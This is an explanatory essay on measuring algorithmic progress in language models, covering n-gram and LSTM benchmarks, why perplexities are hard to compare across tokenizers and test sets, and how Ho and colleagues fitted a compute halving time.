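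At a billion words, however, Kneser-Ney smoothing was still clearly ahead of Stupid Backoff. On the One Billion Word benchmark, Chelba and colleagues measured a perplexity of 67.6 for a Kneser-Ney 5-gram and 87.9 for Stupid Backoff, after rescaling its scores into probabilities, a difference of about a quarter of a nat per word. Training took about 300 processor-hours for Kneser-Ney and 80 for Stupid Backoff.

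### The first neural language models

An n-gram table treats every word as completely different from every other, and more text doesn't solve this basic problem. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a training text containing "The cat is walking in the bedroom". That sentence should make "A dog was running in a room" more likely, but the two share almost no n-grams.

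Their network represents each word by a list of numbers, typically 30 to 100, which it learns during training. To predict the next word, it joins the lists for the previous few words, passes them through a layer of artificial neurons and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, and similar numbers produce similar predictions, so what the network learns about "cat" carries over to "dog". Clustering already did something similar, but it put each word into a single group, whereas lists of numbers can make words alike in some ways and different in others.

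On the Brown Corpus, the best network reached a perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model. On a larger collection of Associated Press news, the perplexities were 109 and 117. For both results, Bengio's team mixed the network's predictions with those of a trigram model. The networks needed a lot of computation for the time because they had to compute a score for every word in the vocabulary at each prediction, while an n-gram model looks up a few entries in a table. Training on 14 million words of news took about three weeks on 40 processors.

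Goodman had already compared an earlier version of this work with stronger n-grams on the same data. The network, mixed with a trigram, had a perplexity of 258, 26% lower than the original trigram baseline's 348. Kneser-Ney smoothing alone brought the trigram down to 316. A clustered 6-gram reached 271, and Goodman's most elaborate n-gram model reached 254.6, slightly better than the network. Goodman still thought the network's results were very good, because it was fairly simple and relied on a poorly smoothed trigram for rare words.

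Bengio's network could only look back a fixed number of words. In 2010, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used a recurrent network, which has no such limit. By averaging several recurrent networks, they cut perplexity by about half compared with a standard n-gram model and reduced speech recognition errors on Wall Street Journal text by about 18%.

Two years later, Mikolov and Geoffrey Zweig published Penn Treebank scores that make the comparison with n-grams easier. Their recurrent network alone had a perplexity of 124.7, only slightly better than the 125.7 of a Kneser-Ney 5-gram with a cache. Giving the network information about the topic of the text and mixing its predictions with those of the 5-gram and the cache lowered the perplexity to 92.0, which suggests that n-grams and recurrent networks were good at different things.

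### Dropout and the LSTM

An LSTM easily overfits a training set as small as Penn Treebank's. When Wojciech Zaremba, Ilya Sutskever and Oriol Vinyals trained one without dropout in 2014, they had to limit it to two layers of 200 units each, and its perplexity was 114.5.

Dropout had not worked well in recurrent networks. Randomly switching off part of the state at every word causes a disturbance that builds up and keeps the network from retaining information. Zaremba's team applied dropout only to the connections from one layer to the next, not to those that carry the state forward in time. This let them train an LSTM with 1,500 units per layer, which reached a perplexity of 78.4. The drop from 114.5 is 0.38 nats, though part of it comes from the larger network. Averaging 38 such networks lowered perplexity to 68.7.

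In 2017, Stephen Merity, Nitish Keskar and Richard Socher found a way to regularize the recurrent connections too. Their AWD-LSTM switches off some of the parameters that act on the state, rather than parts of the state itself, and keeps the same ones off while it processes a stretch of text. It also uses one table of word representations for both input and output, and averages its parameters over the later steps of training. With 24 million parameters, about a third as many as Zaremba's large network, it reached a perplexity of 57.3, compared with 68.9 without the new form of dropout.

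| Year | Model on Penn Treebank | Parameters | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 2 million | 141.2 |
| 2012 | Kneser-Ney 5-gram with cache | 2 million | 125.7 |
| 2012 | Mikolov and Zweig's recurrent network | 6 million | 124.7 |
| 2012 | The same with topics, 5-gram and cache | 9 million | 92.0 |
| 2014 | Zaremba's LSTM without dropout | about 5 million | 114.5 |
| 2014 | Zaremba's large LSTM with dropout | 66 million | 78.4 |
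| 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 24 million | 57.3 |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM with cache | 24 million | 52.8 |

The cache in the last row derives from the one Goodman tested sixteen years earlier, and it still lowered perplexity by 4.5 points.

Model size mattered more on the One Billion Word benchmark. In 2016, Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google trained a series of LSTMs on it, using 32 GPUs for the largest.

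| Year | Model on One Billion Word | Parameters | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 1.76 billion | 67.6 |
| 2013 | Recurrent network with a 9-gram model | 20 billion | 51.3 |
| 2016 | LSTM, 512 units | 0.82 billion | 54.1 |
| 2016 | LSTM, 2,048 units | 0.83 billion | 43.7 |
| 2016 | Two-layer LSTM, 8,192 units per layer | 1.8 billion | 30.6 |
| 2016 | The same, reading words as characters | 1.04 billion | 30.0 |
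| 2016 | Combination of several models | not comparable | 23.7 |

Increasing the number of units from 512 to 2,048 lowered perplexity by about ten points without changing the basic design. Most of the parameters in these models belong to the vocabulary tables, so the total barely changed, but the part mainly responsible for carrying context became much larger. Reading words as characters, a change of method, lowered perplexity by only 0.6 points, but it also removed over 40% of the parameters. Dropout helped even with this much training text, lowering the perplexity of one LSTM with 8,192 units from 37.9 to 32.2.

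### How much of the progress was tuning

While some researchers were enlarging and regularizing LSTMs, others were trying to replace them. By early 2017, a recurrent highway network, which does several steps of processing for each word, had reached a perplexity of 65.4 on Penn Treebank. A recurrent design that Google found by automated search had reached 64.0 with 25 million parameters and 62.4 with 54 million. The LSTMs they beat had scored in the seventies, so the LSTM seemed outdated.

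Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom at DeepMind suspected that the comparison was unfair, because every team tunes its own model more carefully than the older ones it compares it with. A network's score depends on many settings, including the learning rate, the amount of dropout in each part and the sizes of the layers. Melis's team handed all of these to an automatic tuning program and gave each design the same treatment. With about 24 million parameters, the results on Penn Treebank were:

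| Design | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Google's searched design | 64.0 | 59.7 |
| LSTM | 78.4 (Zaremba's, with 66 million parameters) | 58.3 |

The twenty-year-old LSTM now outperformed the newer designs, reversing the earlier ranking, and it also beat them on WikiText-2. Goodman had made the same complaint about weak baselines, but about trigram models rather than LSTMs.

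Tuning explains only part of the LSTM's improvement. Its perplexity fell from 78.4 to 58.3, or 0.30 nats, but the retuned model also benefited from algorithmic improvements that other researchers had developed since 2014, namely better forms of dropout and sharing the input and output word tables. The two newer designs better show the effect of careful tuning alone, since their published versions already had most of these techniques. They gained 0.05 and 0.07 nats, which is small next to the whole fall since 2014 but about as large as the differences between the designs being published at the time.

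Some tuning arguably still counts as progress, because once somebody publishes settings that work well, everybody else can train a better model with the same compute. But finding those settings requires training many networks, and the usual figure for training compute covers only the last one. Melis's results show that the LSTM was a better design for small benchmarks than researchers had thought, but they don't show how it compares at much larger scale.

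### Why there is no good halving time before 2012

The published settings for the later LSTMs are enough for a rough estimate of compute. Zaremba's large network made 55 passes through Penn Treebank, or about 2 × 10^16 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The AWD-LSTM made 750 passes, or about 10^17 FLOP, not counting some final fine-tuning. It therefore had about five times the compute as well as better methods, but Zaremba's network would probably have overfitted with that much compute.

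The 6ND rule doesn't work for n-gram models. Chelba and colleagues trained a 5-gram model with 1.76 billion parameters, for which the rule gives nearly 10^19 FLOP. Training took about 300 processor-hours, which is only about 10^16 operations even at ten billion a second. The rule assumes that every parameter is used on every token, whereas training an n-gram model updates only a few counts per token. Most of the work is sorting and storing these counts, which is not floating-point arithmetic. Processor-hours would be a fairer measure, but few early papers reported them. Goodman deliberately ignored memory and speed, and Brown's team gave no training time.

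Differences between the tests are another reason these results can't be plotted on one curve. Brown's team used the Brown Corpus, and Goodman used business news. Bengio's team also used the Brown Corpus, but with a much smaller vocabulary, and scored words instead of characters.

Even with perfect records, the compute-equivalent gain would often be undefined. Training a 5-gram model on a fixed text ends once its n-grams have been counted, and Goodman found that longer n-grams helped very little. Extra compute therefore could not lower the Kneser-Ney model's perplexity on Penn Treebank from 141.2 to the AWD-LSTM's 57.3. The model could improve only with more text, which would break the benchmark's original rule about training text.

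## Why perplexities from different models are hard to compare

Two models can have very different perplexities on the same test text even if they predict it equally well. Perplexity is an average over tokens, and different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Researchers also give their models different amounts of context, clean the text in different ways, and train on data that resembles the test text to different degrees. Some of these choices change perplexity as much as several years of algorithmic progress.

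### One sentence, three perplexities

Suppose that three models with different tokenizers each give the 30-byte sentence "The thermometer is unreliable." a probability of about 1 in 26 billion, which is a total loss of 24 nats.

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Number of tokens | Loss per token (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | The / thermometer / is / unreliable / . | 5 | 4.8 | 122 |
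| Parts of words | The / therm / ometer / is / un / reli / able / . | 8 | 3.0 | 20 |
| Characters | each letter, space and full stop | 30 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Models that split words into tokens differently can have different perplexities because the later parts of a word are easy to predict once the word has begun. A model that treats "thermometer" as one token might give it a probability of 0.001. A model that splits it in two might give "therm" 0.002 and then "ometer" 0.5, which multiply to the same 0.001. Both models have the same total loss on the word, but the second model's loss is averaged over two tokens, so its perplexity is lower.

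Comparing perplexities across vocabularies confuses people in practice. In *How to compare LMs training with different vocabularies?*, a message to the mailing list of an n-gram toolkit, a user asked about two models with perplexities of 416 and 190. Their total log-probabilities differed by only 1.4%. By these figures, the second model's vocabulary split the text into about 13% more tokens, and its perplexity would have been about 384 if calculated with the first model's token count. The second model also made more errors than the first when the user tried both in a speech recogniser.

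Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* points out a similar problem in a widely used Hugging Face guide. The guide calculates GPT-2's WikiText-2 perplexity per GPT-2 token, whereas published scores are per word of the benchmark. At 1.2 tokens per word, a perplexity of 20 per token is equivalent to 36 per word.

### Bits per byte

The usual solution is to divide the total loss by something that depends only on the text. If a tokenizer cuts a text of B bytes into N tokens and the loss is L nats per token, the total loss is N × L nats. One bit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so:

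bits per byte = (N / B) × (L / ln 2)

For the whole-word model above, this gives (5/30) × (4.8/0.693) = 1.15 bits per byte, and the other two models get the same result. If a paper reports only perplexity, L is the natural logarithm of that perplexity. *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (2024) shows the equivalent relation for bits per character.

Converting a per-token loss to bits per byte therefore also requires the average length of a token on that text. A loss of 2.5 nats at 4.5 bytes per token is 0.80 bits per byte. If a second tokenizer averaged 4 bytes per token, the same 0.80 bits per byte would be a loss of 2.22 nats. Someone who attributed the 0.28-nat difference to better methods would credit the second model with about two and a half years of progress, assuming the published Chinchilla constants and an eight-month halving time.

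Researchers can also divide the total by the number of words, as OpenAI did to compare GPT-2 with earlier models. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a public testing program that reports bits per byte, perplexity per word and perplexity per byte. Marin, an open project that trains language models, documents a method in *Perplexity Gap Analysis* that assigns each token's loss to the bytes the token covers, so that researchers can compare two models on any part of a document.

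None of this is difficult, but researchers have not always done it. Mielke recalls in *Fair comparisons for generative language models* that she started writing a guide to the subject in anger, after reading a paper that claimed its results couldn't be compared with earlier work because the segmentation differed.

### One string, many tokenizations

The total loss in the bits-per-byte formula measures the probability of one way of splitting the text into tokens, rather than the probability of the text itself. A vocabulary that contains "therm", "ometer", "thermo" and "meter" allows at least two splits of "thermometer", and the model gives some probability to each. The probability of the text is the sum over all possible splits. The standard score counts only the split that the tokenizer would choose, so it makes every model look slightly worse than it is.

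*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) argues that researchers should use the full sum over tokenisations, because it better represents what a model can do without the constraint of its tokenizer. But the number of possible tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast method.

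Researchers can still estimate it by sampling some of the alternative sequences. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues did this for a range of models and texts in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023). In most cases, the log-likelihood changed by no more than 0.5%, but the change reached 1–2% for text with long, complex words. At a loss of 2.5 nats, 0.5% is just over 0.01 nats, or little more than a month of progress, so the problem is small enough to ignore for English test sets.

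### What a tokenizer contributes by itself

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer in untrained models, though researchers often describe the metric as tokenizer-independent. Untrained models give roughly equal probability to every token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each token therefore takes log₂ V bits to encode, and a text of B bytes split into N tokens scores (N/B) × log₂ V bits per byte. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token but reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the score was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differed by 0.88 bits per byte before training because one allows tokens to span several words.

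Even before the network is trained, its tokenizer reflects patterns in real text, because its developers built the vocabulary from common strings. Choosing tokens at random therefore produces ordinary English more often than choosing bytes at random.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can have all of these properties:

- only the true distribution of the text gets the best score
- two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score
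- all untrained models get the same score

Bits per byte has the first two properties. The third seems the right one to give up when measuring algorithmic progress, because a tokenizer that helps the whole system predict text better with the same training compute is an improvement in method like any other.

Bits per byte can't distinguish a better network from a better tokenizer. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) gives an idea of the size of the effect. It compares models that used four ways of splitting the English New Testament into tokens, and their results, converted to a common measure, ranged from 1.26 to 1.49 bits per character. For this reason, *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) treats the tokenizer as part of the model and argues that comparisons per word or per character are valid only between models that share a tokenizer and vocabulary. *Paloma* is less strict,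 recommending one fixed vocabulary where possible and bits per byte otherwise.

Another approach is to subtract the loss of a simple model that predicts tokens only from how often each one occurs. Across 56 training runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, but Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this was only because larger models did better on both measures. Once they controlled for model size, the correlation was 0.057, and the two measures favoured different vocabularies.

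A tokenizer that lowers bits per byte may not make a model more useful. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. Across four benchmarks, the strongest correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score was −0.30, on a set of school mathematics problems.

### Unknown words and cleaned text

Bits per byte also requires the model to assign a probability to the actual text, which the older models in Ho and colleagues' dataset often didn't do. If a word is outside a closed vocabulary, the model only has to predict the unknown-word marker, so it gets full credit for predicting that some rare word comes next without identifying which one.

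The effect depends on how often the marker occurs. Suppose that identifying each hidden word would add another 10 nats of loss. On Penn Treebank, where 4.8% of tokens are markers, this would raise the average loss by 0.48 nats and multiply perplexity by 1.6. The average loss would rise by 0.26 nats on WikiText-2 and only 0.04 on WikiText-103, although their test articles are the same. *Low-Resource Language Modelling of South African Languages* (2021) avoids the problem by using models that can spell out any word and scoring them in bits per character. Most of the early models have no such score. Two closed-vocabulary models can still be compared fairly on the same benchmark, because the same words are hidden for both.

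The "de-tokenizers" that OpenAI used for GPT-2 cause a different problem. Because they are reversible, researchers can use the probability of the cleaned text as the probability of the original, but the two versions have different lengths. In WikiText, 8,600 appears as "8 @,@ 600", which takes 9 bytes instead of 5. If a model needs 10 bits to predict the number, that is 1.1 bits per byte of the original text or 2.0 bits per byte of the cleaned text. A published figure is therefore ambiguous unless its authors say which version's bytes they counted.

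### Context, stride and adaptation

Most test texts are much longer than the context a model can use, so evaluators move a window along the text. The distance the window moves each time is called the stride. Suppose the window holds 1,024 tokens. A stride of 1,024 takes the least compute, but the first few tokens in each window have almost no context. With a stride of 512, if evaluators score only the new tokens, every token after the first window has at least 512 tokens of context, but the evaluation takes about twice as much compute. With a stride of one, almost every token has a full window of context, but the evaluation takes about a thousand times as much compute as with a stride of 1,024.

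Ho and colleagues, citing Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, report that a large stride raises perplexity by around 10% at realistic settings. They note that evaluators adopted larger strides as models grew, to save computation. By itself, this makes newer models look worse and algorithmic progress look slower. Maximum context length has also grown over time, which has the opposite effect. Baevski and Auli's transformer improved with longer context without a change to its basic design.

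Some models also adapt to the test text during evaluation. One example is the cache, which lowered the AWD-LSTM's perplexity on Penn Treebank by 8%. Dynamic evaluation goes further by briefly training the model on each passage after scoring it. This is legitimate because the scoring comes first, but the model gradually learns the topic and style of the test article. Published training compute figures usually leave out this extra training.

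Ho and colleagues excluded models with caches and models that look up passages in a database, because they expected these models to scale differently. They don't list dynamic evaluation among the exclusions. They estimate that adaptation can sometimes change perplexity by roughly 10%, about as much as text cleaning does.

### The training text

A model also does better if its training text resembles the test text. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of models with GPT-3's design and 1.3 billion parameters, trained on equal amounts of text. When the training text included Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, perplexity on WikiText fell 32%, from 8.27 to 5.59, which is a drop in loss of 0.39 nats.

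This difference is hard to classify. Choosing better training text is a real improvement, and Ho and colleagues' estimate includes it because their statistical model can't separate it from better use of the same text. But text can make a model better at predicting Wikipedia without making it better for most other purposes. A developer who adds encyclopaedia articles to the training data would appear to have made algorithmic progress when tested on WikiText, even if the model predicts computer code no better than before.

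### Why two test sets have no common zero

None of these corrections makes a loss on Penn Treebank comparable with a loss on WikiText. The lowest achievable loss on a text is its irreducible loss, which is above zero, varies between texts, and isn't known exactly. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* points out that perplexity, unlike accuracy, has no known best value.

Perplexities are hard to compare even when the texts have the same content. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) examined the common practice of comparing models on sentences that are translations of each other. Such sentences have the same meaning but can contain different amounts of Shannon information, which depends on how predictable the wording is.

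The unknown floor also makes it hard to compare improvements. Suppose the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.9 nats on two test sets, one with a floor of 1.7 and the other with a floor of 2.5. The loss above the floor has fallen by 8% on the first set and 20% on the second. If that part of the loss shrinks with compute as it does in the published Chinchilla fit, the first improvement is equivalent to using 1.7 times the compute and the second to using 4.3 times.

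Ho and colleagues partly addressed this by fitting separate constants for each benchmark, so one language model's score on Penn Treebank is never compared directly with another's on WikiText. Their main statistical model omits irreducible loss because their data was too noisy to estimate it well. When they added a separate irreducible loss for each benchmark, the estimated halving time was 8.8 months (95% interval 4.2 to 18.7), close to their main result of 8.4 months.

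The fitted floors are too low to be believable. They were zero for WikiText-103, 0.1 nats for Penn Treebank and slightly below zero for WikiText-2, whereas fits to other text usually put the floor between about 1.7 and 2 nats per token. The check shows that a higher floor didn't fit the data better, but not what the halving time would be if the true floor were near that range.

### The checks on vocabulary and training text

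Ho and colleagues tested the effect of tokenizers by adding a term to their statistical model that depends on the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The term makes little difference in either version of their paper. In the earlier version, the halving time with the term is 8.0 months, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 17.1. In the NeurIPS version, which corrects errors in the data, it is 5.5 months with the term and 6.1 without it.

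Adding a term for vocabulary size could hardly have made much difference, however, because the statistical model already has separate constants for each benchmark, and most models on a benchmark have a vocabulary close to the typical size. That size is about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. Vocabulary size is also a poor substitute for the number of tokens per word, which is what changes the perplexity. The check suggests that most of the dataset is fairly uniform, but it can't correct the scores of the few models with unusual tokenizers.

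The conference version adds a more useful check, classifying every model by whether its training data included the benchmark's training and test texts. About 85% of the models had trained on the training text but not the test text, about 2% on neither, and about 13% on both. Using only the 85%, the team got a halving time of 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months. Contamination therefore doesn't seem to drive the result, although the interval is too wide to rule out a difference of several months.

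### Is a 10% fall each year too large to be an artefact?

Ho and colleagues also offer a general reply to these problems. Their estimate implies that better methods lower perplexity by around 10% a year. They think changes in evaluation could not plausibly account for nearly that much in an average year. The table compares that rate with the effects described above.

| Change | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent at 10% a year | Likely effect on measured progress |
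|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data | −32% | 3.7 years | Faster, if it became more common |
| Parts of words instead of whole words as tokens | about −30% | 3.4 years | Faster |
| De-tokenizing WikiText-103 | about −10% | 1 year | Faster |
| Adding a cache to the AWD-LSTM | −8% | 0.8 years | None, since cache models are excluded |
| Larger stride | about +10% | 0.9 years, in reverse | Slower |

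The reply works well against random inconsistencies. If some teams clean the text carefully and others don't, but the mix stays the same over time, the differences add scatter to the scores but no trend. For changes in evaluation to explain the entire trend, procedures would have to become 10% more favourable every year, which would lower perplexity by nearly 70% from 2012 to 2023.

It works less well against a change that happened once, around the time when large transformers replaced LSTMs. The clearest example is the move to subword tokens. Ho and colleagues cite a case where this move reduced perplexity by 30% in an otherwise unchanged LSTM, and acknowledge that it may exaggerate progress from the first GPT model onwards. Spread over eleven years, a 30% reduction is about 3% a year, nearly a third of the supposed trend. The real bias must be smaller, because most models in the dataset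 kept the benchmark's usual vocabulary. But in a regression on publication date, a single drop can easily look like steady improvement.

The reply is also too demanding, because an artefact can distort the estimate without explaining all of it. In Ho and colleagues' model, the halving time is inversely proportional to the yearly improvement from better methods. If changes in evaluation caused a fifth of that improvement, an eight-month halving time would really be ten months. If they caused half, it would be sixteen.

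Longer context could have an effect of that size. Ho and colleagues combined published relations between context length and loss with rough figures for how fast contexts had grown. They estimated that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may be 10 to 60% as large as the reduction credited to algorithms. If the reduction credited to algorithms includes all of the context effect, and that effect doesn't count as algorithmic progress, an eight-month halving time becomes 9 to 20 months.

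Some of the gain from longer context should count as algorithmic progress, because using a long context well took new methods, such as Transformer-XL's way of carrying information between segments. Ho and colleagues reasonably treat longer context as an algorithmic improvement. But some of the gain comes from giving the model more text during the test, and some comes from extra computation, since the 6ND rule doesn't count the additional attention operations that a longer context requires. The estimate is also rough for these benchmarks, because one of the relations comes from Llama 2 models on other text, and WikiText-103's articles are too short for very long contexts to help much.

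## How a halving time is estimated from published models

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress from published results is to take a well-known language model, find later ones with about the same perplexity, and see how much less compute they needed. When Ho and colleagues tried this, they got a halving time of 14.9 months starting from Megatron-LM and 5.9 months starting from GPT-2, but they had few later models to compare with either. They therefore relied on a regression, fitting one equation to all the models for which they had enough information.

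The equation predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, the size of its training text and its publication date. If models from 2022 predict text better than models from 2018 with the same number of parameters and amount of training text, the equation attributes the difference to better methods.

### The dataset

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers, with scores on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103, and added the 25 evaluations that they ran themselves. To be usable, an entry needs:

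- the perplexity per token on the test text
- the publication date
- the number of parameters
- the number of tokens in the training text

Ho and colleagues report 231 usable models in their main text but 370 in an appendix, and they don't explain the difference. When a paper didn't state a model's number of parameters, they took it from an earlier model of the same design or calculated it from the layer sizes.

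Models from the same paper usually share a tokenizer, a method of preparing the text and a team that tuned them, so ten of them are weaker evidence than ten models from ten papers. One paper supplied 14 models. The main analysis therefore uses at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 models according to the main text and about 35 according to an appendix. As a check, Ho and colleagues also kept all the models and estimated the correlation between the errors of models from the same paper. It was about 0.45, and the halving time hardly changed.

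They excluded models with caches or retrieval, compressed models, models trained to imitate a larger model, and models designed by automated search. The last group includes the design that Google found in 2017.

Of the remaining models, 103 were transformers and 127 were not. Most of the non-transformers were recurrent networks such as LSTMs. The data start in 2012, but the trend for the first five years rests on few models, and the earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014. The data also include few very large models. Among models with known compute, 80% used between 3.6 × 10^17 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and GPT-3 used about thirty times the upper figure.

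The benchmarks do not include One Billion Word, which leaves out the scores of the large LSTMs that Google trained on it in 2016. Those scores are some of the best evidence of how much LSTMs gain from size.

### Adding a time trend to the Chinchilla formula

The starting point is the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Ho and colleagues assume that a better method has the same effect as more parameters or more training text. They replace N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially, where t is the number of years since a reference date:

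N_eff = N × e^(g_N t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D t)

If g_D is 0.9, for example, a year of progress multiplies effective data by e^0.9, or about 2.5. A model trained on 1 billion tokens then has the same data penalty as a model from a year earlier trained on about 2.5 billion.

Putting the effective quantities into the formula gives:

L = E + (A/N^α_param) × e^(−α_year t) + (B/D^β_data) × e^(−β_year t)

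The exponents are now called α_param and β_data to distinguish them from the yearly terms, α_year = α_param × g_N and β_year = β_data × g_D. Each yearly term is the rate at which better methods shrink one part of the loss.

Two changes turn this into the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted. They dropped the irreducible loss E and gave each benchmark its own values of A and B. The result is:

L = exp[a − α_year t − α_param ln(N/N₀)] + exp[b − β_year t − β_data ln(D/D₀)]

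N₀ and D₀ are minimum values from the dataset, and a and b are constants that differ between benchmarks. Writing the terms as exponentials makes the equation easier to fit. Of the ten coefficients, six are benchmark constants and four are the same for every language model in the dataset.

On WikiText-103, the preprint's estimates are a = 0.913 and b = 0.771. With these and the preprint's other coefficients (listed below), a model with 1,000 times the minimum number of parameters and 1,000 times the minimum amount of text has a parameter term of 1.56 nats and a data term of 1.64 at the reference date, for a loss of 3.20 and a perplexity of 24.5. Five years later, a model of the same size with the same amount of text would have terms of 1.53 and 1.37, for a loss of 2.90 and a perplexity of 18.1.

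Without E, these two terms have to add up to the whole loss, including the part that no method can remove. This makes the fitted exponents hard to compare with those from scaling experiments.

### Fitting the equation and choosing a version

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation by minimizing the average squared difference between predicted and actual loss, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (L1 regularization). The penalty pushes a coefficient towards zero unless it clearly improves the predictions, which helps when there are many coefficients and few data points.

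They estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping. This means drawing a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, with some models appearing several times and others not at all, and fitting the equation again. They repeated this 100 times, and the range containing the middle 95 results is the 95% interval.

The equation above is one of 15 versions they considered. Some versions let the yearly terms or the exponents differ between benchmarks, some allow progress only in the use of parameters or only in the use of data, and one gives transformers their own exponents. They tried each version with six penalty strengths, which made 90 combinations, and compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one language model from the dataset, fitted the equation to the rest, predicted the removed model's loss, and repeated this for every model. A version with needless coefficients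 does badly on this test because it fits noise in the data that doesn't help predict the removed model's loss.

The table gives the average squared error for the most informative versions, each with its best penalty. Ho and colleagues added some of these to the 15 only for comparison. They also corrected errors in the data before the NeurIPS version, so its results differ from the preprint's.

| Version of the equation | Error, preprint | Error, NeurIPS version |
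|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| Separate yearly terms for each benchmark | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| Separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| Progress only through changing exponents | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| No progress over time | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |
| No progress over time, separate exponents for transformers | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |
| Total compute in place of parameters and data | 0.7205 | 0.0554 |

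An average squared error of 0.0486 corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 nats, or about 25% in perplexity. In the WikiText-103 example, better methods lower the loss by about 0.06 nats a year, so the typical error equals more than three years of progress. The trend is visible only because the errors partly cancel over many models. If the equation leaves out progress over time, the typical error is 0.25 nats, so including publication date improves the predictions modestly.

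In the preprint, letting the yearly terms differ between benchmarks barely changed the error. Ho and colleagues preferred the simpler version, which also gives a single halving time. That choice is harder to defend on the corrected data, where separate yearly terms reduce the error by about a tenth.

Ho and colleagues rejected the version based on total compute because it ignores the need for both parameters and data. It would predict the same loss for a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens as for one with 10^12 of each. It also produced implausibly short halving times of one to five months. Its prediction error was enormous in the preprint, but on the corrected data it predicts better than the versions with no progress over time. The NeurIPS text still describes it as far worse than all the others. The argument about needing both parameters and data is good regardless of the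 prediction error.

### From the coefficients to a halving time

| Coefficient | What it measures | Preprint (95% interval) | NeurIPS version (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_param | Effect of more parameters | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) | 0.083 (0.058 to 0.102) |
| β_data | Effect of more training text | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) | 0.030 (0.020 to 0.050) |
| α_year | Yearly fall in the parameter term | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.032 to 0.017) |
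| β_year | Yearly fall in the data term | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) | 0.038 (0.017 to 0.082) |

With the preprint's coefficients, the calculation is:

1. Effective parameters grow at g_N = 0.004/0.068 = 0.059 per year. They double in ln 2/0.059 = 11.8 years.
2. Effective data grows at g_D = 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 per year. It doubles in ln 2/0.90 = 0.77 years, or 9.2 months.
3. Compute is 6ND, so the two growth rates add up to 0.96 per year. Effective compute doubles in ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months.

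The preprint's official figure of 8.4 months is the median of the bootstrap results, so it doesn't have to match this calculation exactly.

Ho and colleagues also calculated the halving time in a second way. They found how much the loss falls when compute doubles and is optimally split between parameters and data, and then how long better methods take to produce the same fall. The median was 8.6 months. For small changes, the two calculations are algebraically the same when the split is optimal, so the second helps check the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence.

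The same three steps with the NeurIPS coefficients give a halving time of 6.6 months, compared with an official median of 6.1. With these coefficients, effective parameters shrink very slightly each year, and all of the progress is in effective data.

### Why the yearly terms are uncertain separately

The estimates don't support the conclusion that researchers have learned to use data better but not parameters. In the preprint, the intervals for both α_year and β_year include zero, so neither is statistically significant by itself, although the halving time calculated from them is. In the NeurIPS version, the 90% interval for β_year is entirely above zero, which is somewhat stronger evidence of better data use, but the interval for α_year still includes zero.

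The reason is that the two yearly terms can stand in for each other. When newer models have a lower loss, the equation can reproduce this by shrinking either the parameter term or the data term. Here are three pairs of values, all within the preprint's intervals, that imply nearly the same yearly improvement for the WikiText-103 model at the reference date:

| α_year | β_year | Yearly fall in loss (nats) | Effective parameters | Effective data | Halving time for compute |
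|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.016 | 0.055 | 0.065 | halve in 2.9 years | doubles in 6 months | 7.3 months |
| 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.065 | double in 11.8 years | doubles in 9 months | 8.7 months |
| 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.066 | double in 2.4 years | doubles in 16 months | 10.2 months |

Parameter efficiency is getting worse in the first row and improving quickly in the last, but the halving time for compute differs by only three months. The bootstrap results follow the same pattern, in that samples with a high α_year tend to have a low β_year, and the sum of the two is positive in 95.2% of 1,000 samples. The evidence is much clearer that models improved over time than that they came to use either parameters or text more efficiently.

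### How much the loss falls with more compute

The halving time depends on the exponents as much as on the yearly terms. If extra compute lowers the loss only slightly, a small improvement from better methods is equivalent to a lot of compute.

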